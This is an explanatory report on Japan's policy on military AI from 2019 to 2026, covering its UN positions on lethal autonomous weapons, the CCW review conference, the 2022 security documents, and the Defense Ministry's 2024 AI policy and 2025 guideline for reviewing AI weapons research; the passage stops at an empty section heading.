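# Japan's official position on military AI, from caution to adoption (2019 to 2026)

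## What Japan has told the United Nations about autonomous weapons since 2019

Japan sets out its official position on military artificial intelligence (AI) in government statements to the United Nations about autonomous weapons and in Ministry of Defense documents about using AI in Japan's own forces. In 2019 the government told the UN that it had no plans to build fully autonomous lethal weapons. By late 2026 the ministry was planning to make AI central to how Japan's forces fight and to buy tens of thousands of unmanned systems.

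Japan's armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), follow an exclusively defense-oriented policy. Under this postwar rule, Japan uses force only in response to an attack, and no more than needed.

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack people or targets without human involvement. States have not agreed on a definition. The difficulty is practical because some warships already have defenses that track and shoot down incoming missiles on their own once the crew has switched them on, and few navies would give them up. The Japanese government uses "human involvement" to mean the role that people must keep in decisions to use force.

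States discuss LAWS in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for different types of weapons, each binding only the states that join it. A Group of Governmental Experts has met on LAWS since 2017. The treaty's member states set the group's tasks at an annual meeting and hold a review conference every five years. All of these bodies work by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The UN General Assembly in New York votes by majority, but its disarmament resolutions are not binding.

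The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for Japan at the UN, while the Ministry of Defense equips the SDF. Japan's UN papers are therefore mostly about rules for all states, and only in places about what Japan itself will or will not build.

### The working paper of March 2019

The Japanese government set out its views at length in *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts*, a working paper dated 22 March 2019. In it, the government repeated that it had "no plan to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Japanese delegates had told an earlier meeting of experts in April 2016 that Japan had no plan to develop robots "with humans out of the loop" that might kill indiscriminately. A statement that Japan has no plan is weaker than a pledge, and the wording does not bind later governments.

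Japan wanted new rules to cover only weapons that were lethal, fully autonomous and without "meaningful human control". On lethality, it suggested looking at systems "designed to directly kill human beings". It argued that if the rules also covered non-lethal systems, states would evade them to protect their own security and the rules would lose their effect. Japan, which limits itself to defense, also thought that negotiators might find it hard to tell offensive systems from defensive ones.

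Japan considered meaningful human control indispensable in any lethal weapon. Its one example of such control was a person who knows enough about the weapon and ensures that it operates properly. Human control makes it possible to attribute responsibility for what the weapon does, and it lets people correct errors and malfunctions or stop a system that has run out of control. The government left open how much control is needed and at which stage. Others in Geneva wanted it throughout, from political direction before development to assessment after use. Japan noted the range of opinion and asked for more discussion.

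Japan argued in the paper that research on autonomous technology should continue without restriction, since industry, medicine and disaster relief use the same technology. It also argued that highly automated weapons already in service should stay, because their designers had provided for human control. Japan had told the expert group earlier that it "intends to develop and operate" autonomous weapons with meaningful human control. It expected them to save labor, strike more accurately, cut human error and work long hours without wearing out. It weighed these benefits against one concern, that a state may go to war more readily if it risks fewer of its own people. A speaker had raised this concern at a meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2014.

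Japan's position already included adoption in 2019. On 25 March, Nobushige Takamizawa, Japan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, told the expert group that Japan had not developed fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so. He also spoke of the "positive effects" of autonomous weapons under human oversight, including saving labor and reducing collateral damage. The Associated Press headline, *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019), mentioned only the refusal. Japan was asking for much less than a treaty, although a reader could easily take the headline for a turn towards regulation.

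Japan agreed that rules on fully autonomous lethal weapons "would be intrinsically desirable", but objected that states could not write an effective binding instrument "immediately" because they shared no understanding of "autonomous", of "lethal" or of the form human control should take. For the time being it preferred an outcome document, an agreed text that records common ground, and added that this would not rule out other efforts later. It offered to work with France and Germany, which had announced a political declaration, and suggested that states report every year on how they check new weapons against international law.

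At the CCW's sixth review conference, in December 2021, Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any movement towards the legally binding measures that treaty campaigners wanted, according to The Japan Times (2021). The conference ended without results after eight years of work.

### From "meaningful human control" to "human involvement"

From 2022 Japan wrote jointly with other governments, including the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and South Korea. In March 2023 Japan and these five countries submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons to the expert group, and Poland added its name in May. The draft was based on international humanitarian law, which requires warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

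Japan (2024) next set out its whole position on 24 May 2024, in reply to the General Assembly's request for all states' views on LAWS. It took its description of the weapons and most of its proposed measures from that draft.

| Point | Japan, March 2019 | Japan, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal | "no plan to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" | no intention to develop lethal autonomous weapons "that operate completely without human involvement" |
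| The human part | "meaningful human control" | "human involvement", with "an appropriate level of human judgment" |
| Weapons under discussion | Lethal, fully autonomous, without meaningful human control | Weapons that, once activated, find and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator |
| What no state should have | Rules desirable for the class above, content left open | Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law; lethal autonomous weapons wholly without human involvement |
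| Other autonomous weapons | Outside the new rules | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale |
| Form of the rules | An outcome document; a binding text not possible "immediately" | "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules" |

Japan explained that it had changed its wording because delegations used control, judgment and supervision in several senses, and because what counts as "meaningful" varies with the weapon, how a force is using it and the state of technology. It proposed that states first agree on a "human-centric" principle and on the need for weapons to reflect human intentions. But the change replaced "meaningful", which set a standard, however vague, with "completely without human involvement", which describes an extreme. Taken alone, the new phrase would not cover a weapon in which a person played only a token part. The government narrowed this gap elsewhere in the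 paper by stating that commanders and operators must have sufficient information about the weapon, be able to exercise appropriate judgment and act within a responsible chain of command.

The 2024 text was stricter in another respect. In 2019 Japan had wanted no new rules for weapons that were not fully autonomous. In 2024 it accepted a second tier of limits on weapons that remain lawful. These limits cover the types of target a weapon may attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and they include mechanisms for it to destroy or deactivate itself.

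An officer might launch a drone to search a marked area for two hours and attack any armored vehicles it recognizes, without further approval. Japan wanted to discuss this class of weapon, which its refusal has never clearly covered. On a plain reading of the paper, the drone falls under the limits but not the ban, provided that the officer understands the drone and is accountable for the result.

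Japan also explained its refusal more clearly. It conceded that humanitarian law does not mention human involvement as such. But it argued that a weapon without such involvement may not act as its users intend and so may harm civilians, and that nobody may be able to identify the commander or operator responsible afterwards. The law imposes duties only on people and the parties to a conflict, not on machines. Japan further judged that fully autonomous lethal weapons had "at least in the present moment" not necessarily reached the stage of ensuring compliance. Better technology could remove that last objection, but the argument about responsibility would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

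Japan's position changed most on treaties. In 2019 it treated a binding instrument as premature, and in 2024 it wrote that the outcome did not need to be binding. It argued that rules work only if they are universal, which requires including the states with advanced technology, and that in a "challenging security environment" only consensus brings those states in. It pointed to codes of conduct, guidelines, good practices and political declarations as ways to make progress.

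Much of Japan's position was the same in both papers. Japan held that humanitarian law applies to every weapon and that people, never machines, bear responsibility. It listed saved labor and fewer human errors as benefits, and warned that rules aimed at a technology instead of a weapon could have a "chilling effect" on civilian research. In the 2024 paper, Japan also made commitments about its own conduct, including rigorous testing of equipment that uses AI, attention to bias and training for users. The Defense Ministry's procedure for weapons research followed in the 2025 Guideline.

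### Military AI outside autonomous weapons

In 2024, Japan asked states to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) separately from military AI in general, because armed forces already use AI lawfully in many ways, such as in decision-support tools. On 11 April 2025, again at the General Assembly's request, it addressed the broader subject. Japan (2025) wrote that AI could transform "every aspect of military affairs", from operations to training and supply. It expected AI to improve precision, speed up analysis and reduce errors, and suggested that proper use could help protect civilians.

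It also reported seven fields in which the Defense Ministry was concentrating its use of AI. The first listed was detecting and identifying targets. Another was command and control, the systems and procedures commanders use to understand a situation, make decisions and give orders. It said that AI would support human decisions and that human involvement was "essential when applying AI". A program that picks out targets for an officer to approve is therefore outside every ban Japan has proposed, although it may greatly influence the decision to attack.

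Japan again listed a lower threshold for war among the risks, along with bias, misuse and escalation. It had raised this concern in 2019 but left it out of its 2024 paper. Japan also wanted to prevent AI from helping anyone spread weapons of mass destruction. It welcomed the commitment by the United States, Britain and France to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and called on the other nuclear-weapon states to make the same commitment. For its own forces, the Defense Ministry would refer to the principles in Japan's civilian guidelines for business, such as safety, transparency and accountability.

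Japan asked for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" in this field and proposed no prohibitions. It strongly supported the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2023. Japan has endorsed the declaration and wants more states to join. The declaration suits Japan's general view well because it lets states make public commitments without ratifying anything and allows research to continue.

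In November 2025 Japan (2025) submitted another paper to the CCW, for the annual meeting of its member states. The paper is dated 24 November, ten days after the meeting was scheduled to end. The monitoring group Reaching Critical Will reported that the meeting lasted 31 minutes and that delegations skipped the general debate, so the paper probably stood in for a speech. In under two pages, Japan called twice for "effective rules" and described the security environment as "extremely severe". The paper did not mention human involvement or Japan's refusal to build fully autonomous weapons. This omission is weak evidence of a change in position, because the paper is a general statement that also deals with land mines and unpaid contributions, and the Defense Ministry restated the refusal a year later in the Defense AI Vision.

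### Votes in New York

Japan has been willing to support General Assembly resolutions on LAWS that stop short of a treaty. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General for a report on LAWS. *自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状* (2025), a set of slides by Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (軍縮会議日本政府代表部), records that the G7 countries, including Japan, voted in favor. Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. The resolution led to Japan's paper of May 2024 and to the Secretary-General's report that August, which renewed a call for a binding instrument by 2026. Japan had told him that such an instrument was unnecessary.

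On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called on the CCW's members to move to negotiations on an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus opposed the draft, and China abstained. Japan did not join its ally, the United States, in voting against it.

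### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group had spent three years drafting, as instructed, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

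The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, and much of it resembles what Japan had asked for in 2024. According to 日本時事新聞, the group described LAWS as systems that identify, select and attack targets without intervention by an operator. It called for a responsible human chain of command, limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and ways to deactivate a weapon where feasible. The group agreed that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The ICRC objected that the experts had only confirmed general principles and failed to agree on what to prohibit. It wanted a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behavior users cannot predict. In its 2024 paper, Japan included neither ban and treated predictability as something for developers to improve.

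Three days after the adoption, Ambassador Ichikawa Tomiko spoke for Japan at the meeting that prepared the review conference. In *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, Ichikawa (2026) praised the report as a "remarkable outcome" and asked for norms "both universal and effective". She said it was essential to continue the work within the CCW, which has 128 members "including major players", and to work towards "rules that can command consensus". She neither asked for negotiations on a treaty nor spoke against one.

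The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The United States had proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, arguing that states could revise it easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted a new protocol, with a draft ready in 2027. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, published its own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

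No negotiations followed. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Member states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Under the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the expert group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028 with a recommendation on whether the text should become a binding protocol. The group must now write the instrument itself, which goes beyond its old task of collecting elements.

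Japan took part in the conference, but 日本時事新聞 could not confirm from the published documents what its delegates said. The result matches what Ichikawa had requested in September. Talks continue in the CCW, based on the experts' report, and any rules will need consensus.

The argument for Japan's approach is that a protocol without the United States, China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but not its neighbors' weapons. The news site found this reasoning sound in terms of Japan's national interest. But consensus lets the state that least wants rules set the timetable, and in November 2026 one state could hold up even the agenda. Japan has not always insisted that the major powers take part. When it wrote to the CCW in November 2025, it held the presidency of the meeting of parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, a binding treaty that the United States, China and Russia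 have never joined. Japan accepted a treaty without them for land mines but has so far declined one for autonomous weapons, which it expects its own forces to need.

The expert group next meets on 1 March 2027. The news site urged the government to say publicly before then whether it still holds its 2024 position, which predates both the agreed elements and the American proposal for a non-binding text.

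## The 2022 security documents and their reasons for AI and unmanned weapons

Japan rewrote its defense policy between its UN papers of 2019 and 2024. On 16 December 2022 the Cabinet adopted three security documents in which the government explained why the SDF should rely more on AI and on unmanned aircraft, ships, submarines and ground vehicles. Its reasons were China's military build-up, new ways of fighting seen in Ukraine and Japan's shrinking population.

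### How the three documents fit together

The Government of Japan's *National Security Strategy of Japan* (2022) ranks highest of the three documents and covers diplomacy, the economy, technology and intelligence as well as defense. The government's *National Defense Strategy* (2022) assesses the threats and identifies seven military capabilities to strengthen over about ten years. The Ministry of Defense's *Defense Buildup Program* (2022) lists the units, equipment, research and spending for the first five of those years, fiscal 2023 to 2027 (Japan's fiscal year begins in April).

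According to the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Strategic Annual Report 2022*, the defense strategy replaced the National Defense Program Guidelines of December 2018, and the buildup program replaced the five-year plan of the same date. That plan, the Ministry of Defense's *Medium Term Defense Program* (2018), was meant to run until the end of fiscal 2023, so the government replaced it a year early.

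In the 2018 Guidelines, the government had set out to build a "Multi-Domain Defense Force" that would combine land, sea and air forces with capabilities in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, which carries radio and radar signals. In its white paper *Defense of Japan 2019*, Japan's Ministry of Defense called superiority in these three newer domains essential and named an aging population, falling birthrates and tight finances as limits on Japan's defenses.

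In 2022 the government kept the multi-domain force and still worried about the same limits. But the new defense strategy grouped the three newer domains of 2018 under one of its seven headings and gave "unmanned defense capabilities" a heading of its own. It also included long-range missiles for striking an enemy's territory, a capability Japan had until then chosen not to acquire.

### Tasks, deadlines and money

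The National Defense Strategy argued that unmanned assets are often cheaper than crewed equipment, put fewer lives at risk and can operate for long periods. It said that combining them with AI and crewed forces could be a "game-changer" and give Japan an asymmetric advantage, meaning a way to offset an opponent's strength without matching it. The government wanted to use them for "combat support" as well as surveillance.

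In the buildup program, Japan's Ministry of Defense planned long-endurance drones to watch the sea and reconnaissance drones to collect target information within an enemy's reach. It also planned attack drones, some miniature, that would search for and identify people, vehicles and ships and respond quickly. Unmanned boats would work with warships, underwater vehicles would help Japan gain superiority below the surface, and ground vehicles would help guard bases. Within about ten years, the army was to have one drone unit, the navy two unmanned units and the air force one drone squadron.

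Neither the defense strategy nor the buildup program specifies what role a person must play when an attack drone identifies and strikes a target. The National Security Strategy treats LAWS as a matter of arms control and promises that Japan will take an active part in making international rules. Japan set out its limits on such weapons in its UN papers instead.

The plans for AI itself mostly concerned information. The government wanted commanders to use AI-enhanced networks to decide faster and more accurately than their opponents. The ministry planned research on AI that would help commanders decide by analyzing possible courses of action in a fast-changing battle. At its intelligence headquarters, AI would collect and analyze public information, help judge whether other countries' statements were true, and forecast security trends. When the government directly linked AI to operating unmanned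 assets, it mainly meant using AI to control several at once, and it set a later deadline for this.

| Field | By fiscal 2027 | In about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned assets | Practical use in a wide range of missions, through early production or leasing | Full-scale use; control of several assets at once with systems such as AI |
| Command and control | Faster decisions with the help of AI; more resilient networks | Real-time sharing of information |
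| Intelligence | Collection in near real time, with satellites among the sources | The fullest possible use of AI and other means in collection and analysis |
| Defense as a whole | Japan takes the main responsibility for defeating an invasion, with allied support | Japan can defeat an invasion earlier and farther away |

The buildup program would cost about ¥43 trillion over five years, but the ministry did not publish a separate figure for unmanned assets. The program's purchasing table lists 12 destroyers, five submarines and 65 F-35 fighters, but has dashes instead of quantities for drones and other unmanned vehicles. Most missiles also have dashes, so the missing quantities do not show that drones were a low priority.

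The government's more immediate needs, however, were to buy enough ammunition and fuel, repair equipment that lacked parts and protect its bases. It also wanted to build up capabilities for the future. In the Ministry of Defense's *Defense of Japan 2023* (2023), Defense Minister Yasukazu Hamada named unmanned assets and long-range missiles among the core areas of that future force.

The fiscal 2026 budget includes ¥100.1 billion for unmanned assets as part of a plan for a coastal defense system, according to the ministry's March 2026 slides, *防衛力の変革の方向性②*. That is about 1% of the ministry's record ¥9.04 trillion budget, a total reported in Japan Today's *Japan rethinks defense strategy as Ukraine drone war redefines deterrence*.

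### Counterstrike and the need for targets

Counterstrike capability is the ability to hit an opponent's territory after it has attacked Japan with missiles, to prevent further launches. The government had held since 1956 that the constitution permits strikes on missile bases when no other defense is available, but its policy was not to acquire the means. In 2022 it reversed that policy, citing advances in hypersonic weapons and in salvos meant to overwhelm defenses. It argued that it would be increasingly difficult to counter missile threats fully with Japan's existing missile defenses alone.

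The government maintains that counterstrikes are compatible with Japan's exclusively defense-oriented policy and that Japan still may not strike first. The SDF would use weapons such as American Tomahawk cruise missiles and a longer-range version of Japan's Type 12 anti-ship missile.

A missile that flies hundreds of kilometers is of little use without recent information about its target. The ministry planned to collect this information with satellites and drones, and to assign targets to the army, navy and air force under a single command. The plan required processing large amounts of target data quickly. The ministry did not link AI specifically to counterstrike in 2022, but it later linked the two when it described using AI to find targets and support commanders.

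### China's build-up

The National Defense Strategy called China's conduct "an unprecedented and the greatest strategic challenge". China's published defense budget overtook Japan's in fiscal 1998 and was about 4.8 times as large by fiscal 2022. The Japanese government believed China's actual spending was higher still. China also had more modern warships and military aircraft than Japan. In August 2022, China launched nine ballistic missiles during activities around Taiwan, and five landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone, the waters where Japan has special rights to resources.

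In the strategy, the government wrote that China was speeding up military development based on AI-enabled unmanned assets, and reported more activity by Chinese unmanned assets around Japan. The strategy is good evidence of what worried Japanese planners, but it gives no numbers for these forces and names no systems, so it is weak evidence of what China could already do.

The budget gap supports the argument better. A country that expects to be outnumbered in ships and aircraft has reason to look for cheaper weapons that can threaten an opponent's. But buying drones does not by itself end Japan's dependence on China. Chinese imports dominate Japan's commercial drone market, and experts consider developing drones made wholly in Japan a challenge, according to *Japan says combat drones key to adapting to new warfare* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

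### The lessons of Ukraine

In the defense strategy, the Japanese government first concluded from Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 that Ukraine's defenses had not been strong enough to deter Russia. It argued that Japan should prepare for what a powerful state is able to do, since outsiders cannot reliably judge that state's intentions. It described drones as one feature of modern war, alongside massed missile attacks, disinformation and nuclear threats.

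By March 2026 the Defense Ministry had drawn much more specific lessons about drones. Its slides described how Russia combined cheap attack drones and decoys with missiles in large attacks. Surveillance drones had made troop movements at the front visible to both sides. Ukraine had destroyed expensive Russian ships and bombers with large numbers of cheap "attritable" drones, which forces hope to recover but can accept losing. Ukrainian forces also sent data from the front to developers, who could update the drones very quickly.

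The ministry judged that AI had become an important factor in the outcome of combat. One of its examples was Delta, a Ukrainian system that gathers reports from troops, drones and satellites. AI processes the reports, and once a user enters a target on a touchscreen, the system assigns the most suitable weapons to it. The ministry also described drones that are trained on the weak points of enemy aircraft and choose by themselves which target to attack first and where to hit it. It presented AI's role in setting priorities and attacking as support for human work. That description fits Delta better than it fits a drone making these choices in flight.

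In May 2026, Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said that the United States planned to acquire around a million drones within a few years, and that Russia and Ukraine were buying an estimated five to seven million a year. Japan Today's report did not specify whether the latter figure was for each country or both combined. Manabu Shimamoto of the Japan UAS Industrial Development Association, a drone industry group, argued that drones could now deter an attacker in a way that tanks no longer could, and that Japan needed more than a larger stock of them. Naoaki Hidani, a researcher at the Dentsu Soken Center for Economic Security Research, wanted Japan to start with its political objectives and plan how to end a war quickly, since the debate had concentrated on preventing one.

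The war in Ukraine is an imperfect model for Japan because most of the fighting has been on land. Japan's territory stretches about 3,000 kilometers both north to south and east to west, and an invader would have to cross the sea. Ukraine's use of drones against Russian warships is the closest parallel. In 2022 the Japanese government had already placed special emphasis on underwater vehicles, which suit the country's geography better than the small drones used over trenches.

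The Cabinet adopted the 2026 defense white paper on 4 August. The paper again described China as Japan's greatest strategic challenge and said that adapting to "new ways of warfare" was essential. ABC News reported that it now drew on the use of drones and AI in the Middle East as well as Ukraine. The white paper also put more weight on industry, treating arms production and technology as essential to military power.

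### Fewer people to recruit

The personnel problem affected the 2022 plans most directly. In the buildup program, Japan's Ministry of Defense saw "no prospect of an increase in the number of recruits" and decided not to increase total SDF personnel. It set the army's future strength at 149,000 and planned to move about 2,000 army posts to the navy, the air force and joint units. The government identified ship crews and radar-site staff as groups with too many empty posts.

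For demographic reasons, the ministry planned to replace some crewed equipment. Drones would take over the work of the army's attack and observation helicopters. The navy would reconsider how many patrol aircraft to buy as it acquired long-endurance drones, and would add frigates designed for smaller crews. Bases would need fewer guards.

An unmanned force still needs operators to direct the drones, mechanics to repair them and analysts to examine what they record. The SDF must also protect the drones' data links from jamming and hacking. The ministry planned to expand its specialist cyber units to about 4,000 people by the end of fiscal 2027, and its wider cyber workforce to about 20,000. By March 2026 it considered the numerical target for the specialist units partly met, and its slides shifted the emphasis to quality, especially skills in AI, data and cloud computing. It expected to bring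 in some people with these skills from outside the SDF, where private companies also want them.

The ministry did not estimate in the buildup program how many posts unmanned assets would save after counting this extra work. Replacing a helicopter and its crew may well reduce the number of personnel needed, but adding thousands of drones to the existing force may not, unless one operator can direct many at once. AI control of several assets is therefore very important to the personnel argument. But an operator who supervises many weapons has less time to judge each attack, so trying to save personnel could make it harder to keep the human involvement that Japan has promised at the UN.

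### Why the change came in 2022

China's military build-up and Japan's population decline explain why Japan wanted machines that could offset larger forces and make up for a shortage of recruits, but not why the government acted when it did. Both trends had been under way for decades, and the ministry had already cited the demographic problem in its account of the 2018 Guidelines.

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had promised new security documents in late 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine, so the invasion did not start the revision. The war plausibly added urgency and made a large increase in spending easier to justify. The United States also produced a new defense strategy in 2022, and the Government of Japan called aligning the two countries' plans "timely".

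The war in Ukraine influenced Japan's choice of weapons more clearly after 2022. The 2022 National Defense Strategy contained little about cheap, expendable drones, although the government already valued unmanned assets for their low cost. By 2026 the Defense Ministry was treating the need to field drones in large numbers, accept losses and update them rapidly as central lessons of the war.

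## The 2024 AI policy and the 2025 checks on AI weapons research

In the 2022 security documents, the government planned to use AI in several parts of the SDF but set no general rules for choosing suitable tasks or checking weapons that contain AI. The Ministry of Defense later added both. On 2 July 2024 it published its first policy on using AI, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (the 2024 Basic Policy). On 6 June 2025 it issued the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (the 2025 Guideline), which describes the reviews that AI weapons projects should pass.

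### Starting from a problem

Under the Basic Policy, people first identify a specific problem and then ask whether AI can help solve it. The ministry's reason was that AI finds patterns in data and applies them to new cases but cannot survey a whole situation and work out what the problem is. The ministry also said that AI has little data to draw on when a situation has no precedent.

The ministry considered a task suitable for AI if people had identified the problem, a correct (or apparently correct) answer existed, AI had a function that could produce that answer, and there was enough good data to learn from. It relaxed the data requirement for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

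Some military tasks meet these conditions much better than others. Whether a ship in a satellite image is a destroyer has a definite answer, and analysts can label thousands of images for a program to learn from. No comparable set of correct answers exists for a commander's choice between withdrawing and counterattacking, and the SDF has never fought a war that could supply examples. The ministry still made command and control one of its seven priority areas, but it conceded that real data on large-scale operations would be hard to collect and suggested simulations instead.

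| Priority area | One use the ministry planned |
|---|---|
| Detecting and identifying targets | Sorting radar tracks and satellite images faster than people can |
| Collecting and analyzing information | Searching social media and other online material automatically |
| Command and control | Proposing courses of action to a commander |
| Logistics | Predicting which parts will fail and need replacing |
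| Unmanned assets | Controlling a craft and helping it work with crewed equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Detecting attacks from unusual behavior on a network |
| Office work | Taking over repetitive administrative tasks |

The list is not exclusive, and the ministry encouraged staff to experiment with AI on other problems too.

Under the policy, AI only supports human judgment in all seven areas, and the ministry must ensure human involvement when using it. This rule is broader than the refusal Japan has stated at the UN, which covers only lethal weapons. It is also less precise, because the ministry did not specify who must approve what. The ministry planned to use AI in unmanned assets to control the craft and judge what it should do next. Nobody can approve every turn a drone makes to avoid an obstacle, so "support" must sometimes mean that people set the task and AI carries out part of it.

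Defense Minister Minoru Kihara justified the policy on the day of its release, in the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara* (2024). He cited new ways of warfare, including cyberattacks and the use of AI to help commanders decide, and the need to use people more efficiently as the population shrinks. He believed that AI and cyber technologies had "the potential to overcome such challenges". He also wanted closer cooperation with private companies and other countries. Alongside the policy, he released a strategy for recruiting and training cyber specialists.

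### Data, staff and risk

The ministry acknowledged that it had begun to build the data systems needed to train AI only in fiscal 2023 and that some offices still worked on paper. It planned to catalogue its data, agree on common formats and move the separate systems of the joint staff, army, navy and air force onto a shared cloud as each came up for replacement. Units would then send new data back, engineers would retrain the AI and the ministry would distribute the improved version.

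The ministry planned basic courses for all staff who use AI, programming courses for those who build or maintain it, and practical experience for project leaders. It also expected outsiders to do some of the work. It had been paying outside advisers since fiscal 2020 and hiring AI and data analysts from the private sector since fiscal 2021.

The 2024 policy listed errors, bias from unbalanced training data, and misuse as risks. To reduce them, Japan would refer to its voluntary civilian guidelines for business, though the policy noted that not everything in them suits defense. The policy also promised separate guidelines for weapons research to put Japan's international commitments into practice, including its support for the Political Declaration on military AI.

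### How the 2025 Guideline works

The Guideline covers research and development from the first concept to the end of development, mainly in projects that build prototypes. Like the Basic Policy, it defines AI as software that uses machine learning. Its reviews therefore exclude weapons that pick targets by prewritten rules, however autonomous, although the ministry's general promise to obey the law still applies to them. The ministry would decide case by case how to handle projects already under way in June 2025.

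| Stage | What it checks | Who decides | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Whether the AI's output affects a destructive function | Not specified | Before the other stages | If not, low risk; otherwise, legal and policy review |
| Legal and policy review | Requirement A: the law and human involvement | A ministry meeting with overall authority over AI equipment, including legal experts | Before the project starts | Failure: cancellation. Success: high risk, then technical review |
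| Technical review | Requirement B: seven technical points | A meeting of the ministry's own AI specialists, with outside advice if needed | Before the project, design approval, testing and operation | No consequence of failure specified |
| Self-assessment (low risk only) | Requirement B | The office running the project | At progress meetings and similar occasions | No outside review |

The label "high risk" can mislead, because it applies to projects that the ministry has already judged acceptable in principle and will watch closely. The ministry cancels unacceptable projects before they start, so they have no label.

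Under A-1, the first of Requirement A's two parts, reviewers ask whether the planned weapon can be used lawfully. They check whether its concept includes measures against unnecessary suffering, whether it can attack only military targets, and whether it prevents attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. They also check whether its users can take precautions at every point from choosing a target to attacking it, and whether it complies with other international law and Japanese law.

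The second part, A-2, concerns LAWS. A project fails if it would produce an "autonomous weapon with lethal force that operates completely without human involvement". The Japanese original uses a shorter term meaning "fully autonomous lethal weapon". This test is separate from legality, so the ministry should cancel such a project even if its lawyers believe forces could use the weapon lawfully.

The ministry wrote A-2 in two slightly different versions. The definition forbids a weapon without an appropriate level of human judgment and without a responsible chain of command. Read literally, it might permit a weapon that lacks only one of the two. The reviewers' checklist is stricter, because reviewers use it to check whether the concept allows for both. Under either version, a weapon that attacks without a final approval, like the search drone described earlier, does not automatically fail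 if people exercised enough judgment beforehand.

A-2 is also easier to change than A-1. The ministry called A-2 Japan's current policy and said it would consider changes if international discussions produced new ideas that Japan wanted to adopt. The ministry did not say whether a revision could loosen the test as well as tighten it.

Requirement B is meant to show that the prototype can still meet Requirement A once units use it. The technical reviewers ask whether:

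- the design gives the operator suitable control and defines the operator's responsibility
- operators can understand the system and avoid relying on it too much
- engineers have kept bias within acceptable limits
- the developers have recorded their data, methods and algorithms so that others can check them later
- varied tests, with realistic data, show that the system is reliable and secure
- a safety mechanism reduces the risk of malfunctions and serious accidents
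- the system has safeguards against breaking laws and internal rules in operation

### A worked example: the combat-support vessel

When Japan's Ministry of Defense presented the Guideline, it named four research projects on AI-equipped systems. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (Ministry of Defense, 2025) describes one of them, an unmanned surface vessel that would support crewed warships.

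In its August 2023 evaluation, the ministry said the vessel would carry interchangeable equipment, such as surveillance sensors or anti-ship missile launchers. It would navigate by itself or by remote control from the shore, and submerge when it detected a threat. People would operate the missiles and other equipment remotely. The ministry expected prototypes to cost about ¥24.5 billion and planned to finish testing in fiscal 2030.

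The evaluation predates the Guideline, gives the project no risk class, and does not specify whether AI would help find targets. The rest of the example is an illustration and does not come from the ministry's answers.

The project builds a prototype, so it is the kind of project the Guideline covers. But it began in fiscal 2024, and the ministry could adapt the reviews to the stage the work had reached.

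The project's classification would be open to dispute if AI only steered the vessel while sailors on shore found the targets and fired. The project office could argue that the project is low risk because AI does not affect the missiles. A skeptic could reply that steering a launcher influences what it can hit. If AI also examined the radar picture, marked a ship as hostile and passed its position to the launcher, the project would clearly need the legal and policy review.

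In the legal and policy review of A-1, the project office would have to explain how the system distinguishes a warship from a fishing boat, what happens if a ferry is near the target, and how late an operator can stop an attack. For A-2, it could show that an officer on shore examines each target and orders each launch. A vessel that loses its radio link and then selects and attacks ships by itself would be a harder case. If nobody had set limits on that attack or taken responsibility for it, the ministry would have to cancel the project. If an officer had approved the area and the class of warship beforehand, the reviewers would have to decide whether that judgment was "appropriate".

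In the technical review, the ministry's specialists might ask whether the officer has ten seconds or ten minutes to examine a target, and whether the training data includes the fishing boats common around Japan. They could require tests in rough seas and under jamming, and a mechanism that blocks missile launches when the link fails. They would revisit these points before approving the design, before testing and before units began using the vessel.

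Another project on the ministry's list would probably take the shorter route, with the project office assessing the risks itself. The ministry planned a reusable experimental aircraft to test how AI flies a drone, and its description of the project mentions no weapon. But the ministry also intends to use the aircraft to test AI from other projects. If engineers later put the same AI into an armed drone, its effect on the weapon would have to be assessed then.

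### Predictable rules for companies

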